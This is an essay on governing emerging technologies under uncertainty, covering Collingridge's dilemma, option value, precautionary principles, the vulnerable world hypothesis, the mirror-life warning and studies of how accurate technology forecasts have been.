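Other writers had already defended trial and error as a way to run a society. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted "piecemeal engineering" with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. The piecemeal engineer makes limited changes, expects some of them to fail and watches for unwanted results. Popper adds that limited changes make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If a government changes twenty things at once and crime rises, nobody can tell which change to reverse.

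In his 1959 article on the "science of muddling through", the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that policy-makers do better with small changes to existing policy than with comprehensive plans. The people affected then correct the policy by pushing back, and their adjustments to one another prevent many of the worst mistakes of central planning. An official who plans a new road doesn't have to foresee that it will ruin a street market if the stallholders can object and be heard.

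Popper and Lindblom were mostly concerned with mistakes that a society survives. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse considered more dangerous ones, and asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering had not yet caused the disasters that people feared. They argued that regulators had developed a more cautious form of trial and error. Regulators first took precautions against the worst possibilities, then tested for hazards instead of waiting for accidents, and tightened or relaxed the rules as they learned. For example, biologists began research on recombinant DNA under strict containment, and loosened it as the work came to look safer.

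Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, was more worried about excessive caution. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against harm. He argued that people who follow it lose the benefits of new technologies, including those that would have made them safer, and the knowledge that comes only from trying. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harms, which depends on general resources such as wealth and knowledge. He accepted that anticipating a danger makes sense when people understand it well and think it likely. Morone and Woodhouse would take stricter precautions than Wildavsky against a new chemical whose dangers nobody yet understands.

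In their reassessment, Genus and Stirling argue that Collingridge's lasting contribution is a set of qualities, such as openness, diversity and reversibility, for which people can hold developers to account now, without waiting to see how the predicted effects turn out. They also criticize him for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology or how people without power would get a hearing. They admit that incrementalism fits badly with problems like climate change, which call for large, fast changes. They reply that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains.

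### What waiting is worth

Economists can estimate the value of keeping a decision open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and its costs were uncertain. They showed that people who expect to learn more have a reason to delay, even if they are indifferent to risk. Other economists call the gain from delaying such a decision an option value.

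The following numbers are purely an illustration. A technology yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a probability of 0.3 that using it in the second period will cause a loss of 60, and people find out between the periods whether it will. They have three choices:

- **Adopt irrevocably.** They receive 10 twice and face an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18, so adoption is worth 2.
- **Wait.** They give up the first 10 and adopt only if the technology proves safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.
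- **Adopt, but keep the ability to leave for 5.** They receive 10 in the first period. In the second they receive 10 with probability 0.7 and pay 5 to leave with probability 0.3, so this choice is worth 10 + 7 − 1.5 = 15.5.

Somebody who ignored the chance to learn would adopt at once, because 2 is more than nothing. But waiting is worth 5 more than that, and adoption with a way out is worth more than twice as much as waiting. Leaving doesn't even have to be cheap. If it costs c, reversible adoption is worth 17 − 0.3c, which stays above 7 until c reaches about 33, more than three times what the technology yields in a period. (All this assumes a single actor, with no rival who might take the market in the meantime.)

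Now suppose that people can discover the harm only by using the technology. If they wait, they know no more in the second period than in the first, and adopting then would have an expected value of 10 − 18 = −8. They would therefore decline, so waiting is worth 0, while the reversible trial is still worth 15.5. This is a simple case of Wildavsky's argument, since people who make the cautious-looking choice learn nothing from it.

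### How much correctability to buy

The illustration also raises a problem for Collingridge, because it starts with a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 60, and he thought nobody could have such numbers. Croy makes this his main objection. Correctability costs money, and a developer can't spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so somebody must decide how much to spend. In the illustration, the ability to leave for 5 adds 13.5 to the value of adoption. If the probability of harm were 0.01 instead of 0.3, it would add only 0.45. People will almost certainly make some mistakes with any new technology, but they can't infer from this whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense.

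Croy adds that people in complete ignorance have no reason to prefer a correctable technology to any other and might as well choose at random. People may also have good reasons to accept a less flexible technology when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He thinks that knowledge usually lies between ignorance and certainty. In 1990 people could predict much more about electric cars than anybody in 1908 could about cars. He therefore recommends that some, though not necessarily all, of the technologies under development at any time should be correctable.

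Collingridge's partial answer to this was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what it will encounter. Croy's own case, computers in schools, is an example. The computers could either take over teaching decisions or give teachers better information for making them. He thought the second use easier to correct because teachers can adapt to situations that nobody planned for, and one can see this without forecasting what computers will do to education. But knowing which option is easier to correct doesn't settle how much more a school should pay for it.

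So Croy is right that correction needs some foresight, namely a rough idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes might be. Perhaps a comparison with similar technologies is enough to provide this. Premise (1) requires much more foresight than that, since a school can buy a system that is easy to replace without knowing why it might later want a different one.

### A model of gradual adoption

In the illustration everyone adopts at once or nobody does. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a technology should spread through an economy with many sectors. Their new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

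In the main version of the model, a planner acting for society should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain the value of the output the old technology would have produced, plus the harm the new one does beyond its benefits, where δ measures the damage. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and g_O and g_N are the two technologies' growth rates.

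As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology improves, so more sectors pass the test. The planner starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Adoption typically begins slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the initial probability of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. After 40 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 3 per cent by Bayes' rule. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60 years.

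In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. A short delay also gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. The case for slower adoption depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should lead to faster adoption.

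In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but a uniform tax can't change the order. Regulators can change it with a "sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until the technology has proved relatively safe.

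These results depend on several strong assumptions. The planner is neutral about risk, has no foreign rivals and knows the probability of disaster at the start. People also learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Without this last assumption, people might learn nothing by waiting, as in the second version of the illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Collingridge rejected the Bayesian tradition, but this argument for going slowly comes from it.

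The economist Joshua Gans is more favourable to correction after the fact. He finds that liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause, works better in many scenarios than restrictions imposed in advance. Courts have the advantage of knowing what harm occurred. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a firm that will have closed before the harm appears, or whose assets are tiny compared with the damage it could do.

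### Harms that come late, last for ever or happen only once

Delay weakens this method. Suppose, in the illustration, that people learn the truth only after the second period has begun. The best plan with a way out is then to use the technology for one period and then give it up whatever happens, which is worth 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 15.5. Leaded petrol is a real example, since people burned it for decades before most governments removed it. Defenders reply that people can look for harm sooner. Morone and Woodhouse wanted deliberate testing, and the think tank Demos Helsinki recommends continuous testing and early, frequent contact between regulators and developers. This will find many harms earlier, but only if the testers know roughly what to test for. Before scientists understood how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, even a diligent laboratory would probably have passed them as safe.

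Irreversible harms raise a different problem, because the damage remains even after a government withdraws the technology. Wildavsky would reply that refusing a technology also does permanent harm, for instance when patients die because regulators kept a drug off the market. He is right that refusal isn't automatically safe, but his argument is less persuasive when adopting a technology could do far more harm than refusing it. Collingridge's response was stricter, since his definition requires the damage from a mistake to be small and easy to remove. He thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. His view therefore implies restraint with the most dangerous technologies, and its defenders have to explain how rival states would all come to practise it.

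People can learn from errors only if they survive them, and some harms could be catastrophic the first time they occur. If a harmful technology in the illustration did its damage in the first period of use, a reversible trial would be worth −2.5, and it would be better not to try the technology. Morone and Woodhouse would answer that people can take initial precautions and learn from small failures that warn of large ones. Nuclear engineers, for example, can learn from a faulty valve without waiting for a meltdown. This works when similar but smaller failures happen before a catastrophe, but with Bostrom's machines that copy themselves in the wild, even the first escape might be catastrophic.

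The hardest cases for this view may be technologies that become entrenched before any harm appears. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process entrenches the technology, so it becomes harder to change as people learn about its effects.

Defenders can reply that Collingridge's warning signs are visible early, so people can avoid the worst entrenchment without knowing what harm to expect. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate advanced AI now, before they know which rules they will need. They argue that waiting is dangerous because AI capabilities can advance within months, whereas earlier technologies took decades to spread.

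Preparation of this kind should help, but the warning signs are not fully reliable. The car of 1908 would have shown few of them. Cars were small, people bought them one at a time, and they ran on existing roads. The rigidity came later, with the suburbs and filling stations. A small trial would not have revealed the smog, because a few hundred cars do not produce any. To keep the car correctable, a city would have had to go on paying for its trams for decades while most of its residents were buying cars, without knowing what it might need the trams for.

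## The view that partial foresight is enough to act early

People can often name the danger a technology poses, and sometimes that is all they need to act early. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so a government in the 1920s could have kept it out of petrol without predicting how many cars people would buy. By contrast, a city that kept its trams in 1908 as a precaution would have been spending money to guard against a danger that nobody could name.

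Writers who hold the third view generalize from cases like this. They deny premise (1) as stated, because deciding to act early usually requires much less than a full forecast. It may be enough to know how a technology would do harm, how bad the worst case is, or which of two technologies should come first.

### Giving fears more weight than hopes

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued for acting on the worst case. He thought technology had given people the power to affect the distant future without the ability to predict it. He concluded that they should deliberately imagine what could go wrong, which he called a "heuristics of fear", and pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss.

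One of Jonas's reasons was that evolution works in small steps and can tolerate many errors, while large technological projects take big steps and can't. He also thought people were free to begin such a project but became less free as it gathered momentum. His main reason was moral. Anyone who acts puts other people's interests at some risk, but he held that nobody may risk humanity's existence in an attempt to make life better.

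Jonas's point about momentum is close to Collingridge's dilemma of control, but the two drew different lessons. Collingridge wanted people to keep their mistakes small and correct them, whereas Jonas wanted them to refuse the first step if it might lead to catastrophe. Jonas's rule is hard to apply because people can imagine almost any invention causing one, and he was rather vague about how credible a fear has to be before they should act on it.

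Diplomats and campaigners have tried to turn similar ideas into rules, known as the precautionary principle. The weak form holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. A group of academics and campaigners came close to this in the Wingspread Statement of 1998.

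The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that nobody can follow the strong form consistently, because precautions carry risks too. For example, a government that rejects nuclear reactors as unproven and burns coal instead probably causes more deaths than it prevents. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson cites estimates that radiation from Chernobyl will eventually kill about 4,000 people, and that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. If the government applies the same principle to coal, it may have to do without the electricity. Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of precautions because they notice vivid risks and forget the others.

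This is a convincing objection to the strong form as a general rule. It doesn't apply to the weak form, which Sunstein accepts, and he also allows special precautions against catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they can't assign reliable probabilities, some of the other options have outcomes they couldn't accept, and they care relatively little about what they would gain from a riskier option. A country whose only alternative to reactors is coal doesn't meet these conditions, but a country deciding whether to build a weapon it hardly needs may well meet them.

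### Joy's call for relinquishment

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to apply precaution to whole areas of research. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons because one person might someday misuse them with cheap equipment, and because their products might copy themselves.

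His remedy was "relinquishment", holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to a press report circulated by the research institute IATP, he cited the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

Within weeks, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid published a reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he extrapolated from the technology and left out the people who would resist or regulate it. Forecasters had made the same mistake about nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of the reply, they recall that in 1974 experts expected the United States to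 have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because protesters, regulators and worried neighbours had greatly slowed the industry's growth.

Genetically modified crops met similar resistance in the late 1990s. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced hundreds of millions of dollars in costs when traces of it turned up in other grain.

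These examples count against Joy's claim that society had no brakes, but they do little to weaken the case for early action. The people who slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops were often acting on partial foresight, and Brown and Duguid concede that a warning can prove false because people heed it. The brakes they describe also worked on power stations that nobody could hide and companies that needed customers, whereas Joy worried about individuals working in private. Sceptics make bad forecasts too. In 2001 Brown and Duguid mocked natural-language processing as forever just around the corner, but computers now hold fluent conversations.

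Brown and Duguid were more convincing about the harm that exaggerated threats can do. The economist Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that population would far outgrow the food supply. He was wrong about the next two centuries, but they point out that his forecast gave English politicians a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws.

Still, heeding warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. Suppose that each precaution costs $1 million and that one warning in twenty is right. Heeding them all costs $20 million for every harm avoided, which is worthwhile if the harm would have cost $1 billion but not if it would have cost $10 million. The result depends on how often warnings of a given kind prove right and on how much people give up by heeding them, and giving up a whole field of knowledge could be a great loss.

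### Knowing about a harm and being able to prevent it

Parson offers a way to tell in advance which warnings a society can act on. He separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it. Knowledge means understanding what the risk is, which activities affect it and how they cause harm. The capacity to control it requires technical skill, competent administration, legal authority and enough political support.

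The two often conflict, as Collingridge said, but Parson finds that the degree of conflict varies greatly between cases. Looking back over about forty years, he describes three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have found much harder to manage.

| Kind of risk | Example | Knowledge | Capacity to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed fairly well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Pollutants from a new combustion process | Good, because the chemistry is known | Regulators have suitable tools, though industry resists |
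| Complex system with precaution built in | Civil aviation | Too weak to calculate rare accidents reliably | Strong, with competent operators and several layers of backup |
| Extreme risk from research itself | Early recombinant DNA experiments | Very weak, with experts divided on whether the risk is real | Strong, because funders and a small community can pause the work |
| *Managed with difficulty* | | | |
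| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Chemicals that disrupt hormones | Disputed at first | Weak, because the products are already in wide use |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones | Poor until many people use them | Weak, because rules must reach private behaviour |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology | Uneven, because one name covers many activities | Weak, because rules miss their target or are easy to evade |

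The most useful lesson for acting early is that a new technology need not do harm in a new way. A newly invented process will still consume known materials and emit known gases. An old substance can also turn out to do harm in a way nobody suspected. Rachel Carson showed in the early 1960s that certain synthetic chemicals build up in animals' bodies. Thirty years later other scientists found that some of the same chemicals disrupt hormones at much lower concentrations. Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

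The research cases are harder to interpret. Scientists paused recombinant DNA work in the 1970s, assessed the danger and resumed with tighter laboratory rules. Physicists considered whether collisions in new particle accelerators could set off a process that would destroy the Earth, and decided to go ahead. Nothing terrible happened in either case. Parson counts these as possible successes, but he admits that the experts may have known so little that their assessments were a ritual and humanity was lucky.

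To improve knowledge, he wants risk assessors to take disciplined speculation more seriously and to ask how people might want to use a new capability before there is evidence of how they do. To improve control, he would accept rules that are somewhat too strict at first, including restrictions on research and advance limits on particular uses. Officials would then tighten or loosen them as they learned more. His example is gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when he wrote. He thinks that once thousands of people can alter microbes at home, governments can either intervene earlier in research or hope for the best.

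Parson acknowledges that all this would move power from elected bodies towards technical experts and raise questions about accountability and how companies could appeal. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* argues that advocates of early intervention make bold calls to action but rarely provide a plan for carrying them out. This criticism partly applies to Parson, who doesn't specify what evidence should lead an agency to loosen a rule.

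Experiments may help with the risks that depend on people's responses. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) recommend simulating a future technology and recording how people behave with it. They began studying self-driving cars years before anyone could ride in one as a taxi. They found that people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. Regulators could therefore anticipate a conflict between the public good and what sells. One weakness of the method, which Rahwan and colleagues discuss, is that volunteers today may not behave like the people who eventually live with the technology.

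### Changing the order of arrival

Someone who expects a dangerous technology to arrive anyway can still try to develop protections against it first. This strategy is called differential technology development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Sandberg distinguishes several ways to protect people. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks. The military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people without changing the threat. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals do.

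Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues argued in 2022 that the approach requires people to anticipate or identify what the technologies will do, and to change when one arrives relative to another. They found that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

Experts have often failed to anticipate a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. But Sandberg thinks anticipation is easier when the risk follows from what defines the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive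 than ordinary ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Cryptographers know that a fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, and they don't need to know who will build one or whose secrets the builder would read to start designing replacements now.

Differential development also needs less coordination than a ban. Suppose that 20 laboratories can each release something harmful, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be beneficial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg observes that the same effect helps when the project is protective, because one funder can pay for it even if 19 others fail to see its value. But that funder also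 decides alone whether the project is protective, so the original problem returns if that judgment is wrong.

Misjudging how technologies interact can make matters worse. A protective technology may depend on the dangerous one, so slowing the dangerous one may also delay the protection. Or the protection may make a risky product easier to sell, as Dafoe suspects happened when safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback.

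Slowing science as a whole could also weaken defence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a simple model in which large organizations use the newest capabilities for defence while small, dangerous groups lag some years behind. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is then

(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

where s and o measure how readily science yields each kind, g is the rate of scientific progress and T is the length of the lag in years. If the lag is 20 years and progress slows from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent, (1 + g)^T falls from 1.81 to 1.22, so the defenders lose about a third of their relative advantage.

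The model leaves out weapons that large states use against one another. The ratio may also matter less than whether even one attack is unstoppable, and faster science would make that attack possible for small groups sooner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives much the same reason for pessimism about relying on defence, which would have to work in every relevant domain.

Delaying a dangerous technology can help even if people learn nothing about it in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes an extension of its model in which a harmful technology can become safe as people develop laws and safeguards. This happens more slowly the more widely people have already adopted the technology, so adopting it more slowly at first gives them time to prepare for the harm as well as learn about it.

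### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All these proposals assume that somebody can identify the danger in time. Bostrom considers what would happen if nobody could. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn also contains at least one black ball, a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilization by default.

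He illustrates this mainly by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In 1933 Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He did not know then that a bomb would require several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why. Sooner or later somebody would have used the method to destroy a city.

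The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

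To be safe from every such technology, people would have to change at least one of these conditions. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against individuals would require real-time surveillance of everyone, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the technology was invented. A defence against dangerous rivalry between states would require much stronger global governance. Such a system would need very little foresight about particular technologies, because it would guard against all of them, but it would need more coordination than people have ever achieved.

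The main objection is that a worldwide surveillance system could become a catastrophe itself. Whoever controlled it could suppress opposition everywhere, and no free country would remain from which to challenge them. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Collingridge would have objected that adopting a single, enormous system with no alternative would be among the hardest decisions to correct.

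Bostrom is more cautious than some of his critics suggest. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the reason to want surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and notes that he also discusses their dangers. This is reasonable, but nobody knows that probability, and history provides much more evidence for the danger of tyranny than for the black ball.

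He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures are much easier to accept, and they are possible only because people already know something about where the danger lies.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life is a chance to try this approach on a technology that does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves, but organisms use only one version of each type. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) explains that DNA has right-handed building blocks and proteins have left-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse the handedness of all these molecules.

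In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts their fear that the bacteria could evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants. Dozens of experts, including two Nobel laureates, had spent months on the question, and they published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. They had no reliable estimate of how likely such harm was, but according to an extract in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

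They asked for something narrower than Joy's relinquishment. According to presentations to the National Academies, they wanted to see work continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines. They opposed funding for research aimed at creating mirror life or establishing the key technologies for it.

Most of what followed has been meetings and statements. Scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and in October *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) described a gathering of researchers, biosafety officers and congressional staff in Washington. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a biotechnology conference signed an entreaty against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee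 recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, said he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

Some scientists think the alarm about mirror life has gone too far. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article from April 2026, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that a Dr Perrin thought the scientists who issued the warning said too little about how immune systems might respond and about the many drugs that could help. Those scientists answer that medicines would be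 very hard to distribute worldwide during a pandemic and could not protect wild plants and animals.

Zhu's argument supports a narrow rule more than it supports having no rule. If mirror bacteria are decades away, laboratories would lose almost nothing by promising now not to make them, and that promise will be harder to obtain once they have invested in the work. But a ban on all mirror chemistry would sacrifice possible medicines to prevent something that may never become feasible. It is hard to decide where to draw the line between acceptable intermediate steps and those that bring a mirror organism too close. The line may also have to move. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that further progress could make it cheaper and open to more actors.

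Parson's framework would predict fairly good control of mirror life so far. The danger comes from research that few laboratories could attempt and that funders can refuse to pay for. Almost nobody would gain by being first. At one conference in 2025, no participant argued that the potential benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. The case is therefore a poor guide to technologies that many people want.

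The case also shows how easily someone could misjudge a protective technology. Sandberg's list of ways to contain modified organisms includes a proposal to give them a genetic code so different that they could not exchange genes with natural ones. He adds that researchers would have to make sure these organisms gained no advantage over others. Mirror bacteria would take this incompatibility to an extreme, and it might let them escape predators, viruses and immune systems.

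### Early rules and established companies

Early rules can also protect companies already in a market. Canada banned margarine from 1886 until 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. Sandberg finds that established industries have often sought restrictions on competitors while claiming to act in the public interest, and that banning a young technology can affect how it later develops.

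Early action is especially open to this kind of abuse. When there is little evidence, officials depend on people who know the industry, many of whom work for the companies that a newcomer would hurt. The newcomer has few customers to speak up for it. A rule can also become entrenched, just as a technology can, because those who benefit from it will resist its repeal, as the dairies did for six decades.

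Established companies also gain from the absence of rules. They often resist controls on products they already sell, so a government that always waits for complete evidence doesn't escape their influence. Governments can reduce this influence by regulating what causes the harm instead of a particular product. A limit on a toxic ingredient applies to every company that uses it, old or new, whereas the ban on margarine helped the dairies regardless of what the margarine contained.

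## How well the effects of technologies have been foreseen

Acting early works only if people can foresee some of a technology's effects. The evidence so far for premise (2), that people have repeatedly failed to foresee important effects of technologies, consists of a few striking cases, such as smog, but such cases are easy to find for either side. A few researchers have instead collected old forecasts and scored them for accuracy. The scores depend heavily on what the forecasters were predicting.

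There are at least four things to predict about a technology. With the contraceptive pill, a forecaster in 1940 could have tried to say:

1. that chemists would find a contraceptive women could take by mouth;
2. when it would go on sale (American regulators approved the first one in 1960);
3. who would use it, and how;
4. what wider effects this would have on marriage, education and work.

Rahwan and colleagues list women's greater participation in the workforce and new norms about premarital sex among the contraceptive pill's effects. A chemist who got the first prediction right could easily have missed these effects. Premise (2) is mainly about the fourth kind of prediction, but the main studies that score predictions deal mostly with the first two.

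### What nobody can know in advance

Karl Popper thought that one kind of foresight was impossible as a matter of logic. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

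Popper was arguing against "historicism", the belief that a science of history could predict a society's future as astronomers predict eclipses. He attributed this belief to Marxists, among others. His argument also applies to technology, since new technologies depend on new knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on step (2). Anybody who could state today exactly what chemists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery. In 1930, for example, nobody knew how chlorine destroys ozone, so anybody who correctly predicted what the new refrigerants would do to the ozone layer would have had to discover that chemistry first. Popper also argued more formally that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

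Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people can often tell that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, engineers had not settled on the basic plan for getting there and back, but many rightly expected to manage it. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that follow from what people already know, such as the harm from burning a known poison. Popper stressed that he had not ruled out every social prediction, and that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions.

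A harm is logically impossible to foresee only if it depends on facts nobody has discovered yet. Historians would have to determine how many harms are of this kind.

### Whether and when a technology will arrive

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only its method and its time horizon made a statistically significant difference. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year, as Kott and Perconti (2018) explain in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 for 2010 had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded,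 but only 14 per cent of those looking further ahead did.

Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late, so a planner can't correct a forecast by adding a few years.

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favorable result. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s works, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored each prediction from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, on whether the technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted as existing if somebody had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it to at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

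Most of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from how the studies scored predictions. Suppose somebody in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this a success because the weapon existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it a failure because the weapon arrived more than seven and a half years early. Kott and Perconti mostly measure whether technologies arrive, while Fye and colleagues mostly measure when, which people are considerably worse at predicting.

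The army study also has weaknesses that probably raise the score. Nobody asked ordinary readers in the 1990s to make the same predictions, so it is hard to say how difficult they were. Kott and Perconti also left out technologies that arrived without anybody predicting them, an omission they call perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others. But they removed the forecasters' caveats too, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a flat prediction, which may have made some careful forecasters look worse.

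Forecasts about information technology did much better than forecasts about physical things. Predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found the same pattern in a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications were right. Albright attributed this to the steady rise in capability and fall in cost, which were already visible in 1967. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of foresight, because forecasters could extend the trend without knowing which inventions would continue it.

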